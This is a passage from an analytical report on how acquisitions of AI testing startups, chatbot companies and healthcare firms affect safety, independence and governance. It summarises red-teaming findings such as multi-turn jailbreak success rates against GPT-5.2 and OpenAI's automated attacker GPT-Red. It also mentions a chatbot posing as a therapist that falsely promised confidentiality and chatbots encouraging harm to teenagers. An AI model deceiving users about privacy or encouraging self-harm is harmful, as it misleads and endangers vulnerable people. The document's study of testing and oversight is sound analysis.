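American agencies have looked into all three deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid a merger review. Reuters reported in July that the commission had asked Amazon for details about its Adept deal. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google's agreement with Character.AI broke competition law. The reported inquiries concerned market power and the avoidance of review. An agency that won such a case might undo a licence or impose a fine, but neither remedy would return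 a startup's testers to their old jobs.

### The sale of what was left

On 14 October 2026, two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the planned sale of user data.

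The company announced the winning bids on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered more than $32 million for the chatbot service, including the brand and the AI models. Disney offered $20 million for assets including a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Together, the bids come to about 2% of what Google had reportedly paid two years earlier for its own licence and the staff it hired. The company's value had fallen for several reasons since then, but the gap suggests that little of the original price was for the service people used.

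*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. This partly meets the states' request. The exclusion depends on how well Character.AI can identify minors, some of whom presumably gave a false age. Adults' chat histories will move to the buyer so that those users can continue their conversations.

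The sale will also transfer the models. Before the auction, Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company might have built the models from data it had no legal right to collect, and that the court should pause the sale until it knew. Withholding a child's account does not remove what a model has already learned from that child's messages. Jones also described a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist told a user that everything would stay "just between you and me". Whether or not that promise was legally binding, the chatbot could not keep the conversation private once the company put its records up for sale.

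The buyer says it will maintain Character.AI's safety standards. It would take on few of the company's old obligations, because the company asked to sell its assets free of all claims as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, many people with claims from before the sale will have to seek payment from the money left in the bankrupt company, alongside its other creditors. The court scheduled its hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. The court can set conditions on what the buyer receives, but the sale does not include the researchers who built the original models, who went to Google in 2024.

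## What happens to an AI testing company's independence when it is bought

When Google hired Character.AI's researchers, the chatbot's users lost people who could have investigated its faults. The sale of an AI testing company can also affect people with no connection to the company or its buyer, because the company looks for faults in other organizations' systems. The buyer may make one of those systems, or it may sell to or compete with the companies that make them.

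Much of an AI testing company's work is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Testers may try a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, or prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document that the model will read.

An AI developer that buys a testing company has reason to want few published faults in its own models and many in its rivals'. A security or consulting firm that buys one usually has no leading model to protect, but it earns money by repairing or installing AI systems, and test results can raise or lower those earnings.

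### OpenAI buys one of its critics

Promptfoo, founded in 2024, makes software that companies use to attack their own AI applications. It also used to publish tests of new models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 at about 10 a.m. on 11 December 2025, and Promptfoo had its first critical finding by 10:29, according to its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025). The testers' attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when they made harmful requests plainly and 78.5% of the time when they built up to the same requests over several messages.

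For the second figure, Promptfoo switched off the model's reasoning and counted an attack as successful if any one of several attempts worked. With a little reasoning switched on, the rate fell to 61.8%. OpenAI had itself disclosed in its safety report that one version of GPT-5.2 resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor. But Promptfoo gave customers an outsider's figures, and advice on what to do about them, on the day of release.

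Three months later, on 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo. The team joined a week later, according to Promptfoo. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the software would remain open source and keep supporting many developers' models and serving existing customers. OpenAI (2026) said it would continue the open-source project and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents. Neither announcement promised separate management or the freedom to publish faults in OpenAI's models.

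OpenAI seems to have kept the promises about the software. Promptfoo's project page still lists support for Anthropic and other competitors, and the code is still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source packages, also listed the MIT licence in a record last synced on 7 June. In June OpenAI (2026) announced it was winding down its own testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead, so it has a reason to maintain the tool.

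The licence gives these promises some force. If OpenAI dropped support for Anthropic's models, anyone could keep developing the last version that supported them. The tests also run on the user's own computer, so a competitor can use the free software without showing OpenAI the results. But a test suite goes out of date unless someone keeps adding attacks, and the 23 people who knew this one best went to OpenAI.

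Outsiders also can't learn about an attack from open code if nobody has added it. Suppose a Promptfoo engineer discovers a jailbreak that works only on OpenAI's newest model. An independent company might add it to the public software that afternoon. OpenAI would probably want to repair the model first, which is responsible if it takes two weeks but looks more like concealment if it takes a year. In both cases, outsiders would see a test suite without that attack.

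The published findings have fared worse than the code. Promptfoo published 45 blog posts in 2025, including guides to attacking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In a 4 August 2026 copy of the blog's post list, the latest post is dated 12 March, four days before the team joined OpenAI. Promptfoo had gone 145 days without a post, compared with a previous longest gap of 52 days in the list. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 during that time, and Promptfoo posted no test of it on the blog.

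The blog may have gone quiet for innocent reasons. A startup's blog is partly advertising, and OpenAI has little need for the publicity. The engineers may also have been busy with Frontier or have published elsewhere. The silence is therefore no evidence that OpenAI suppressed a finding, but readers still lost a critic that used to test OpenAI's models on release day.

OpenAI also sells a managed red-teaming service to large companies. Its guide to the service, *Red teaming*, forbids customers to use the service to "analyze or report vulnerabilities" in open-source or other third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. Some limit is sensible, because customers could otherwise attack systems they have no right to test, but it is odd that the permission has to come from OpenAI rather than from the code's owner. The guide does not connect this service to Promptfoo's technology, and it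 recommends the free software separately.

Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an analyst's note, predicts that companies using several developers' models may come to see Promptfoo as biased and prefer neutral alternatives. It does not establish that any customer has left. Two of the three alternatives it names also have larger owners, although these are security companies rather than AI developers. Palo Alto Networks announced its purchase of Protect AI in April 2025, and Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX that November.

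### What testers can do from the inside

Promptfoo's founders had a good reason to sell to OpenAI. They wrote that it would give them "access to research at the model and inference layers", meaning the model itself and the systems that run it. Before the sale, they couldn't start testing GPT-5.2 until its public release, but as employees they can look for faults in a model early enough for OpenAI to retrain it.

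The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that took only six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. A tester on OpenAI's staff could have had the problem fixed and repeated the attack.

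Outsiders get some early access to models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 partners before release, although it concerned real uses of the model rather than determined attempts to break it. Independent firms can also publish results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* measured how well the model could hack and found that it beat GPT-5.4. Such a result is a warning, but a developer can also use it to advertise the model, so its publication is weak evidence that OpenAI would welcome a report on failed safeguards.

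Testers inside an AI company can also use their attacks to train its models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its successful attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6. One technique that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6. No outside firm could have made that improvement by itself. TechRepublic adds that the results came from OpenAI's own evaluation framework and still need independent testing.

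Training on attacks makes that outside check more necessary. A model trained on a set of attacks will do better against them than against unfamiliar ones. If OpenAI trained its models on Promptfoo's new attacks before making them public, those models would score well on Promptfoo's tests and competitors' models would look worse, even if everyone acted honestly. GPT-Red is not known to be Promptfoo's work, so this bias is a risk that has not been observed.

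The founders make a strong case for having good testers inside OpenAI, but a weaker one for buying Promptfoo. OpenAI could have hired other testers, or given Promptfoo early access under a contract and left it free to publish.

### Buyers that repair or install AI

Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, was already an investor in the testing startup Robust Intelligence when it completed its purchase of the company on 24 September 2024. *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (Cisco, 2024) describes a plan to build the startup's technology into Cisco's products, where it would test customers' models and block attacks on them. Cisco promised customers better protection but did not promise that the testers would be independent.

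CrowdStrike, another security company, agreed in November 2026 to buy two testing companies but had not yet completed either purchase. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports prices of $400 million for Fiddler, which monitors AI agents at work, and $95 million for Dreadnode, which runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents before companies deploy them. At the same time, CrowdStrike announced controls that protect running agents and a switch that stops them. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, argued that companies will use more agents if they are certain they can stop them.

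Dreadnode will therefore look for faults on behalf of CrowdStrike, which sells protection against them. It will have no reason to hide weaknesses in a customer's agent, and might even exaggerate them, because they help to sell that protection. But a finding that an agent had got past CrowdStrike's own controls would be awkward for the company, so customers who want to know about such failures would do better to ask someone else.

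Owners of this kind can still publish useful comparisons of models. F5 sells network security, and its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98 in August and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini a 92. Few people would have trusted this ranking if Anthropic or OpenAI had owned the company that produced it, whichever model ranked higher.

A consulting firm's conflict of interest is harder to see from outside. Faculty, a British AI company, had advised OpenAI and Anthropic on safety, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Accenture (2026) announced on 16 March that it had completed its purchase of Faculty, without disclosing the terms. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that Accenture is also one of four consulting firms OpenAI has enlisted to bring Frontier to large companies. Accenture could therefore lose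 business if Faculty's safety staff found a serious fault in OpenAI's models.

Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, became Accenture's chief technology officer while continuing to run Faculty. That gives him more influence than Faculty's size would suggest, since its roughly 400 staff joined a firm of about 784,000. He could use that influence to protect Faculty's safety work, but he now also has to consider the rest of Accenture's technology business. Neither Faculty nor Accenture has disclosed whether Faculty still tests models for OpenAI or Anthropic.

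Some buyers want testers mainly for their own products. Haize Labs, a New York startup, had helped OpenAI and Anthropic test and safeguard their AI, according to *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Scott, 2026). Beacon, a Toronto holding company that announced its purchase of Haize in September 2026, will focus Haize's testing on the 45 software companies it owns, according to *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026). Some of those companies serve campgrounds and construction firms, which could hardly have hired such specialists themselves. But the Haize team will also lead the building of the AI that Beacon's companies use, so it will be testing its own work, and the leading laboratories may have one fewer outside tester.

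Makers of programming tools are now buying AI testing companies too. Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI in August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Testing companies can also raise money without being sold. Alice, which attacks models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, raised $140 million from investors that month, according to Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*. It avoided being owned by an AI developer, but it still depends on developers' fees.

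### What the rules for auditors would forbid

Financial auditors face the same temptation, because they examine companies that pay them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, and collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress tightened the rules in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which works alongside the independence rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X. None of this applies to AI testers. If it did, they would have had to give up some of their work:

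| Rule for auditors of listed American companies | Testing it would rule out |
| --- | --- |
| A client may not invest in its auditor, or agree to do so | Promptfoo on OpenAI's models, from the day OpenAI agreed to buy it; Robust Intelligence on Cisco's products, even before the sale |
| An auditor may not have a direct business relationship with a client, or a significant indirect one, beyond its professional services and ordinary purchases | Faculty on OpenAI's models, because the SEC counts an auditor's parent as part of the auditor |
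| An auditor may not design a client's financial information systems or do its managers' work | Haize on the AI it builds for Beacon's companies; Dreadnode on agents that rely on CrowdStrike's controls |
| An auditor may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on its audit in the previous year | Nothing here, because these testers moved with their whole company |

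These rules stop an auditor from auditing particular clients, but they don't forbid the sale of the auditor. An ownership rule like the one for accounting firms would have blocked the purchases. Most American states require licensed accountants to own a majority of any firm that signs audits, so neither a software company nor a consulting firm could buy one outright. Private equity investors get around this by buying a firm's tax and consulting business and leaving the audit practice with its partners. OpenAI could have done something similar by buying Promptfoo's commercial product and leaving a small independent company to publish tests of models.

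Applying strict independence rules to every testing company would go too far. Outsiders rely on an auditor's opinion, whereas Promptfoo mostly sold a tool that companies used to check their own work. Who owns such a tool matters little, as with accounting software. The case for strict rules is much stronger for published verdicts, such as the one on GPT-5.2. Even there, AI testers have no equivalent of the agreed accounting standards that auditors apply, so no standard defines how many successful jailbreaks are too many.

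Auditing also offers an answer to the argument about access, since auditors see a company's private records without belonging to it. If managers withhold records, the auditor can refuse to give the clean opinion that a listed company needs. The law also forbids the company's officers to mislead the auditor. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually refuse to show an outside tester an unreleased model and launch it anyway, though at least one American state will soon require outside audits of the largest developers.

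## What measured outcomes after acquisitions in other industries show

Too few AI testing companies and robotaxi developers have been sold to calculate how a sale affects safety on average. Researchers have more data on nursing homes, hospitals and factories, because hundreds have been sold and many must record deaths, infections or injuries. Most sites like them kept the same owners, so researchers can compare the two groups. These records show how many people were harmed, whereas Kim's study of startup workers measured only how many left.

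Many of the buyers were private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and a large amount of debt that the purchased company must repay. They usually sell the company within three to seven years.

### Before and after, with a comparison group

Suppose a buyer takes over 20 factories where 60 of every 1,000 workers suffer an injury each year. Three years later the rate is 57, and the buyer announces that safety has improved. But at 100 similar factories that nobody bought, the rate fell from 62 to 52 over the same years, perhaps because safer machines had come onto the market. If the purchased factories had followed that trend, their rate would have fallen to 50. The estimated effect of the purchase is therefore

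(57 − 60) − (52 − 62) = 7

extra injuries per 1,000 workers a year.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different rates, because the method compares only the changes. But it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the purchases. Researchers can't observe whether that is true, so they check whether the two groups' rates were moving in parallel in the years before the purchases. If the purchased factories were already falling behind, the buyer may have chosen factories in trouble.

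The workforce covered by an injury rate can also change. If the new owner closes a company's foundry and keeps its packing line, the rate falls even though no job has become safer.

### Deaths in nursing homes

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. They compared these with other for-profit homes, using records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. About 18% of the patients died during their stay or within 90 days after it.

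In a simple difference-in-differences comparison, the increase in the death rate was 0.3 percentage points, or 2% of the average. But after the purchases, the homes began admitting healthier patients, with less dementia and depression, which would have hidden some of the harm.

To correct for this, the researchers compared patients by how close they lived to a nursing home owned by private equity. People tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the nearest one is owned by private equity has almost nothing to do with how ill they are. The comparison therefore comes close to assigning patients to homes at random. Measured this way, going to a home owned by private equity raised the risk of death by 1.95 percentage points, or 11%. The researchers calculated that this meant about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

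The larger estimate strictly applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, but a further analysis gave a similar figure for the average patient. When the researchers repeated the calculation as if each purchase had happened three years earlier, they found no significant effect on deaths, which is good evidence that the homes were not already getting worse before they were bought.

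The homes cut front-line nursing hours per patient by about 3% and increased the hours of registered nurses, who have more training. Using earlier research on staffing, Gupta and colleagues calculated that the front-line cut would raise the death rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is only an eighth of the total increase they estimated, so either something besides staffing caused most of the additional deaths or the estimate is too high.

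### Falls and infections in hospitals

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals. Using almost five million Medicare stays from 2009 to 2019, it counted harms that Medicare regards as preventable, such as falls, severe pressure sores and certain infections. After the acquisitions, these harms rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays, or 25%, relative to the comparison hospitals. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose 38% even though the acquired hospitals inserted 16% fewer lines.

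Infections after certain operations doubled at the purchased hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 surgical stays, while they fell from 17.5 to 12.6 at the others. Relative to the others, the rate at the purchased hospitals rose by 15.7, or by 16.0 after adjusting for differences between patients. But the data are compatible with anything from a relative fall of 2.3 to a relative rise of 34.2, so the increase could be due to chance.

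Deaths in the purchased hospitals fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. These hospitals were admitting slightly younger patients and transferring more of them to other hospitals, so some deaths may have happened elsewhere instead. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) found that hospitals' patient mix also changed after private equity purchases, with the share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, falling by 12%.

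Kannan also led a study of emergency departments, published in September 2025. Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that deaths there rose by seven per 10,000 visits, or 13%, after private equity purchases. The hospitals had cut spending on emergency department salaries by 18% relative to the comparison group, so staffing cuts are a likely explanation for the increase. However, the hospitals made similar cuts in intensive care, and deaths there did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*.

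Results outside hospitals and nursing homes can be much milder. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no clinically meaningful change in hospital admissions and slightly fewer emergency visits after private equity firms bought primary care practices.

### When one hospital buys another

A hospital that buys another hospital already knows the business, as Aurora did when it took over Uber's self-driving unit. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 hospitals bought by other hospitals or hospital systems between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that were not bought. Death and readmission rates did not change significantly. Patients' ratings of their stay worsened by 0.17 standard deviations, which the researchers compared to a fall from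 the 50th percentile to the 41st.

The purchased hospitals also improved by 0.22 standard deviations on a measure of clinical practice, according to a news summary by Stanley. The measure combined seven indicators, such as whether patients got the right medicine on time (NIHCM's *Research Insights*). But the improvement had started before the purchases, so Beaulieu and colleagues did not credit it to the new owners.

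Hospital acquisitions in Germany seem to have saved lives. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* reports that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by almost a tenth over the three years after an acquisition. The acquired hospitals became more likely to have a cardiac catheterisation laboratory, where doctors can reopen a blocked artery, and had more nurses per patient for about two years. The new laboratories are a plausible cause, because the improvement was among patients who needed them.

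### Injuries at work

In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) found that private equity purchases made work safer. They used the federal government's injury survey to follow 395 workplaces, each with at least 100 employees, whose parent companies were publicly traded until private equity firms bought them. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry.

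Before the purchases, these workplaces had 6.7 injuries per 100 workers a year. The rate then fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group, depending on the adjustments. The fall began in the second year, perhaps because new owners need time to change how people work.

Employers report these injuries themselves, so a new owner could have lowered the rate by discouraging reports. But federal safety inspectors, arriving unannounced, also found serious violations 22% to 29% less often. This is good evidence that the workplaces had become safer. Cohn and colleagues found no such improvement after purchases of private companies, but they had only 108 of those workplaces and could have missed a modest improvement.

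By contrast, Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety at American coal mines got worse under publicly traded owners, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. The decline was also concentrated in communities where the previous private owner had stronger local ties.

The main estimates are:

| What changed hands | Outcome | Estimated change | Range at the 95% level |
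| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US nursing homes, to private equity | Deaths during a stay or within 90 days | 1.95 percentage points higher | About 0.6 to 3.3 higher |
| US hospitals, to private equity | Preventable harms per 10,000 stays | 4.6 higher | 2.0 to 7.2 higher |
| US hospitals, to other hospitals | Patients' ratings, in standard deviations | 0.17 lower | 0.07 to 0.26 lower |
| German hospitals | Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack | 1.24 percentage points lower | 0.44 to 2.04 lower |
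| US stock-market companies, to private equity | Injuries per 100 workers a year (smallest estimate) | 0.74 lower | About 0.2 to 1.3 lower |

### Why harm rose in some places and fell in others

Private equity firms cut different kinds of jobs in hospitals and factories. In nursing homes, hours fell for front-line staff, who help patients move about and keep rooms clean enough to prevent infection. Employment fell much more in Cohn's sample, by about 13%, but it fell most at workplaces that already had few injuries, so the cuts probably removed mainly office staff. One retailer reduced its administrative staff from 350 to 60.

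*Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* attributes 40% to 45% of the extra deaths in for-profit hospitals to staffing. It also reports that 81% of nurses there lacked confidence that managers would resolve safety problems, compared with 65% in non-profit hospitals. This is a rare measurement of safety culture, but the paper compares types of owner rather than hospitals before and after a sale, so the for-profit hospitals may have differed in other ways.

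Debt seems to make safety worse in every industry where researchers measured it. Interest payments at the nursing homes more than tripled after the purchases, and ratings and staffing fell further at homes that already had large liabilities. The investment firm Carlyle bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain then had to rent them. The Washington Post found that care deteriorated after that sale, and the chain entered bankruptcy in 2018. Factory injuries also fell less when a purchase added more debt, though the evidence for this is weaker. The factories got safer despite their debt, so debt alone can't explain the difference between them and the nursing homes.

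The effect of a new owner's time horizon may depend mainly on how it compares with the old owner's. A private equity firm that plans to sell in five years is less patient than a family that has run a nursing home for decades, but it may be more patient than shareholders who expect higher profits every quarter. A former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that his firm sometimes expected earnings to fall for two years while it invested, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Injuries fell most at companies that had shown signs of short-term pressure from the stock market. The coal mines also fit this explanation, since they moved from private owners to the stock market. The explanation is still speculative, because Gupta and colleagues found no clear difference between funds that were close to their deadline and funds that were not.

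Customers could do little to make the nursing homes maintain the quality of care. Families struggle to judge quality, and the government provides 75% of the homes' revenue at daily rates that do not depend on it. Admissions rose by 3.3% after the purchases even as care got worse.

A factory injury can stop production, raise insurance premiums and bring lawsuits and fines, so it costs the owner money even if customers never hear about it. Companies whose injury rates fell most were also more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. An owner that wants only profit therefore has a reason to prevent injuries. Workers who lost their jobs did not benefit. In Blumberg's *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts*, Cohn says workers "might be more likely to get laid off", but those who stay are less likely to get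 hurt.

Financial penalties do not always work, however. Medicare pays hospitals less if they do badly on preventable harms, but those harms still rose at hospitals after private equity firms bought them. The most likely reason is that the hospitals saved more by cutting staff than they lost in Medicare payments.

### What applies to AI and self-driving companies

The findings on interest payments and rent have little bearing on DeepMind, Cruise and Zoox, because their buyers, Google, GM and Amazon, are not private equity firms. These buyers covered the startups' losses and did not buy them to load them with debt and sell them within a few years. Purchases by other hospitals and by publicly traded mining companies are closer comparisons, but their results conflict, so they give no good reason to expect that a large company's purchase of a startup will usually make it safer or less safe.

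The startups also differed from the typical nursing home or factory, which does much the same work before and after a sale. Cruise had no public taxi service when GM bought it, so it had no earlier crash rate to compare with its later one. It also had no profits that GM could increase by cutting staff. An owner is more likely to put financial pressure on a young, unprofitable company by demanding revenue by a certain date or threatening to stop funding it.

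A change in where robotaxis drive can distort their crash rates, just as a change in patients can distort death rates in nursing homes. The simple comparison of nursing homes found an increase in deaths less than a sixth as large as the one the distance method found. If a robotaxi company's new owner moved half the fleet from city centres to quiet suburbs, crashes per mile would probably fall even with the same software. A fair comparison would have to match the type of road, the time of day and the weather.

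The contrast between nursing homes and factories suggests that owners will protect safety better where harm is public and expensive. Robotaxi crashes happen in the street, and after Cruise's crash GM lost its permit and paid a settlement of at least $8 million. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to starve herself does so in private, and she may not recognise the harm. If the pattern holds, buyers of chatbot companies will be more tempted to cut safety spending than buyers of robotaxi companies. Lawsuits like those against Character.AI could reduce that temptation by making the harm expensive.

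Safety testers are more like front-line nursing staff than office staff. Their absence may do serious harm, but they can look like overhead on a budget, and customers rarely see them at work. Nursing homes cut front-line hours immediately after a sale, so counting testers and the hours they spend on each release could give a warning long before any injury.

Yearly rates are least useful for the rarest and worst harms. Kannan and colleagues did not separately examine air bubbles in the blood or transfusions of the wrong blood type, because these were too rare even across almost five million hospital stays. A company's injury rate also does not rise when it postpones a repair. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180, managers had removed a new pressure valve from the draft budget two years in a row, according to the investigation that Cohn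 and colleagues cite. The old valve's failure contributed to the disaster. Injury figures for those two years would not have shown any effect from either decision.

There are far fewer AI companies than hospitals, which makes this problem much worse. Suppose an independent AI company would cause a catastrophe once in 50 years on average, and being acquired doubles that risk. Researchers who followed five acquired companies for five years each, or 25 company-years, should expect half a catastrophe at the original rate and one at the doubled rate. The chance of seeing none is 61% (e^(−0.5)) at the original rate and still 37% (e^(−1)) at the doubled rate. To have a good chance of detecting the increase, they would need about 400 company-years, or 80 years of following the same five companies.

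Near misses are common enough to count, and a rise in them could reveal a growing risk much sooner than accidents would. Zoox's monthly reports to NHTSA include near misses, but they began five years after Amazon bought the company, so they cannot show whether the purchase changed anything.

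## Which governance terms have held, and who can enforce them

Accident counts reveal rare dangers too late, so anyone who wants a startup's safety practices to outlast its sale has to secure them in advance. Founders can write terms into the sale contract, and governments can impose obligations that owners cannot waive. The strength of these protections depends on who can enforce them, what triggers them, whether the owner can change them alone and how long they last. DeepMind's ban on military use, for example, was written into a contract, but outsiders could not enforce it.

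### The board that Unilever agreed not to remove

The sale contract that courts have tested most thoroughly protects the social mission of Ben & Jerry's. The ice cream maker had campaigned on political causes since its early years, and in April 2000 its board accepted an offer from the consumer goods company Unilever that valued it at $326 million (Unilever, 2000). Like a safety term, the contract had to let other people keep control of certain decisions even though Unilever would own all the shares.

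The merger agreement between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever created a board of eleven. Seven were independent (Class I) directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever picked one director and appointed the chief executive, who also had a seat. It promised not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. Co-founder Ben Cohen later filed the agreement in court as an exhibit to his declaration (Cohen 2022, *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*).

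The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. To protect the brand, a majority could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. Unilever had the final word on the annual business plan and only had to consult a committee of the board before replacing the chief executive. The agreement also stated that Unilever kept responsibility for everything not given to the board, which is residual control in Hart's sense.

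A safety board with the same powers could veto a launch, but the parent company could still cut the testing budget and fire a chief executive who sided with the board.

The arrangement seems to have worked for two decades. The board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). This court brief gives only the directors' and the foundation's side. It also quotes a Unilever lawyer, Ronald Soiefer, as saying "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock" to explain why the board would last.

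### How the arrangement broke down

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its parent company, Unilever, responded by selling the local trademark rights to an Israeli businessman, and Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever to block the deal (Fortune, 2022). They settled in December 2022. According to the directors' brief, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to make payments to human rights groups and Palestinian farmers.

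The independent directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and a post criticising Donald Trump, and had forced out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. Unilever denied censoring the company and said Stever had resigned voluntarily.

Unilever then spun off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum, which took over Ben & Jerry's in December 2025. Within days Magnum introduced new eligibility rules for directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. By late January six of the eight directors were gone, three of them because of the term limit, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle*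 (2026) reports that Magnum also changed the bylaws to let the board meet without independent directors.

Magnum said it had not removed anyone, because the directors had become ineligible. It also said it had only asked them to comply with a code of business integrity dating from the original purchase, according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). Magnum has a point about the code, since the merger agreement required every director to follow Unilever's code of conduct. Its case for the term limit looks weaker, because the agreement set one-year terms but no maximum number of them. A promise not to remove directors also gives them little protection if the owner can create new grounds for disqualifying them.

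### What the directors could take to court

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, could sue on the company's behalf. The directors' powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include suing in the company's name, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). Castel acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board.

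The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules. They may also sue on their own behalf over missed payments under the 2022 settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

This result fits a clause near the end of the merger agreement that lists who may enforce which terms. Anyone who was a director just before a breach can enforce the rule on removing directors. But it lists nobody outside the contracting companies who can enforce the board's authority over the mission and the brand. Those companies were Ben & Jerry's and a Unilever subsidiary, Conopco, so Unilever controlled both sides of the contract once it owned Ben & Jerry's.

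The agreement named two people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, who could jointly enforce two other promises, a two-year limit on job cuts and a five-year commitment to stay in Vermont. Conopco had to pay their reasonable legal fees. The sellers therefore knew how to make a promise enforceable, but they did not do this for the promises meant to last indefinitely.

Suppose a robotaxi startup had sold itself under this contract, with a safety board in place of the social mission board, and the parent opened service in a second city after the safety board voted against it. On Castel's reading, the directors could not sue in the startup's name to stop the service. If the parent then disqualified them, they could challenge that, but Castel's ruling came eight months after the first removals and decided only which claims could go ahead. A better contract would name people who can ask a court to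 halt the launch, require the parent to pay their legal fees, and forbid new eligibility rules without the board's consent.

Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors five days after the ruling and said it planned to replace its foundation. Cohen considers the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they gave Ben & Jerry's the governance that the merger agreement requires, according to Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech. They may be as outspoken as the old board, but seeing what happened to their predecessors may make them more cautious.

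### Paying founders when the buyer breaks its word

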